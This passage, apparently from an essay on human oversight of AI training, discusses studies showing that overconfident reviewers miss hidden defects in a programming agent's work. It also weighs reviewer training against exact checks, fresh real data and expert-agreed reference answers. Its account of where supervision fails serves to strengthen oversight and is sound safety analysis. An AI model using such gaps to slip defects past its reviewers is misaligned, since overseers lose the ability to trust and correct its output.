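Reviewers' confidence is no better a guide. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people supervising a programming agent and found that they were often highly confident while missing hidden defects. In a study with logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people who had used AI later did worse without it than their assisted scores suggested. Skill therefore has to be tested without AI.

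### Spending the money elsewhere

There is a good case for spending less on reviewers and more on exact checks or fresh data. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) distinguishes tasks that a program can check, such as formal proofs, from open-ended work such as research, which needs trusted workers or expensive human oversight. Where an exact check exists, practice schedules and planted errors for routine reviewers add almost nothing.

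Fresh real data can be an alternative to human review on the remaining tasks. In the illustration, making accurate real data 10% of each training set corrects the shared error almost as fast as resetting the reviewer's standard by 5%. With both, the error halves about every 10 rounds. Real data reach the model directly, so they help even when reviewers are tired or deferential. The choice depends on price, but the illustration does not show how many known cases it takes to reset a reviewer's standard by 5%.

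But a team has to choose fresh data before it knows where the model will go wrong, whereas reviewers see the model's newest output, including mistakes nobody anticipated. Someone also has to check that supposedly fresh data are accurate and that a model did not write them, which takes the same independent judgement that the remedies are meant to protect.

If three outside experts agree on the answer to a difficult question, a team can use that answer to test its reviewers, correct their standard and provide reference data for the model, without paying for each separately. For summaries and advice, paying for such answers is probably a better use of money than asking the same reviewers to read more samples.
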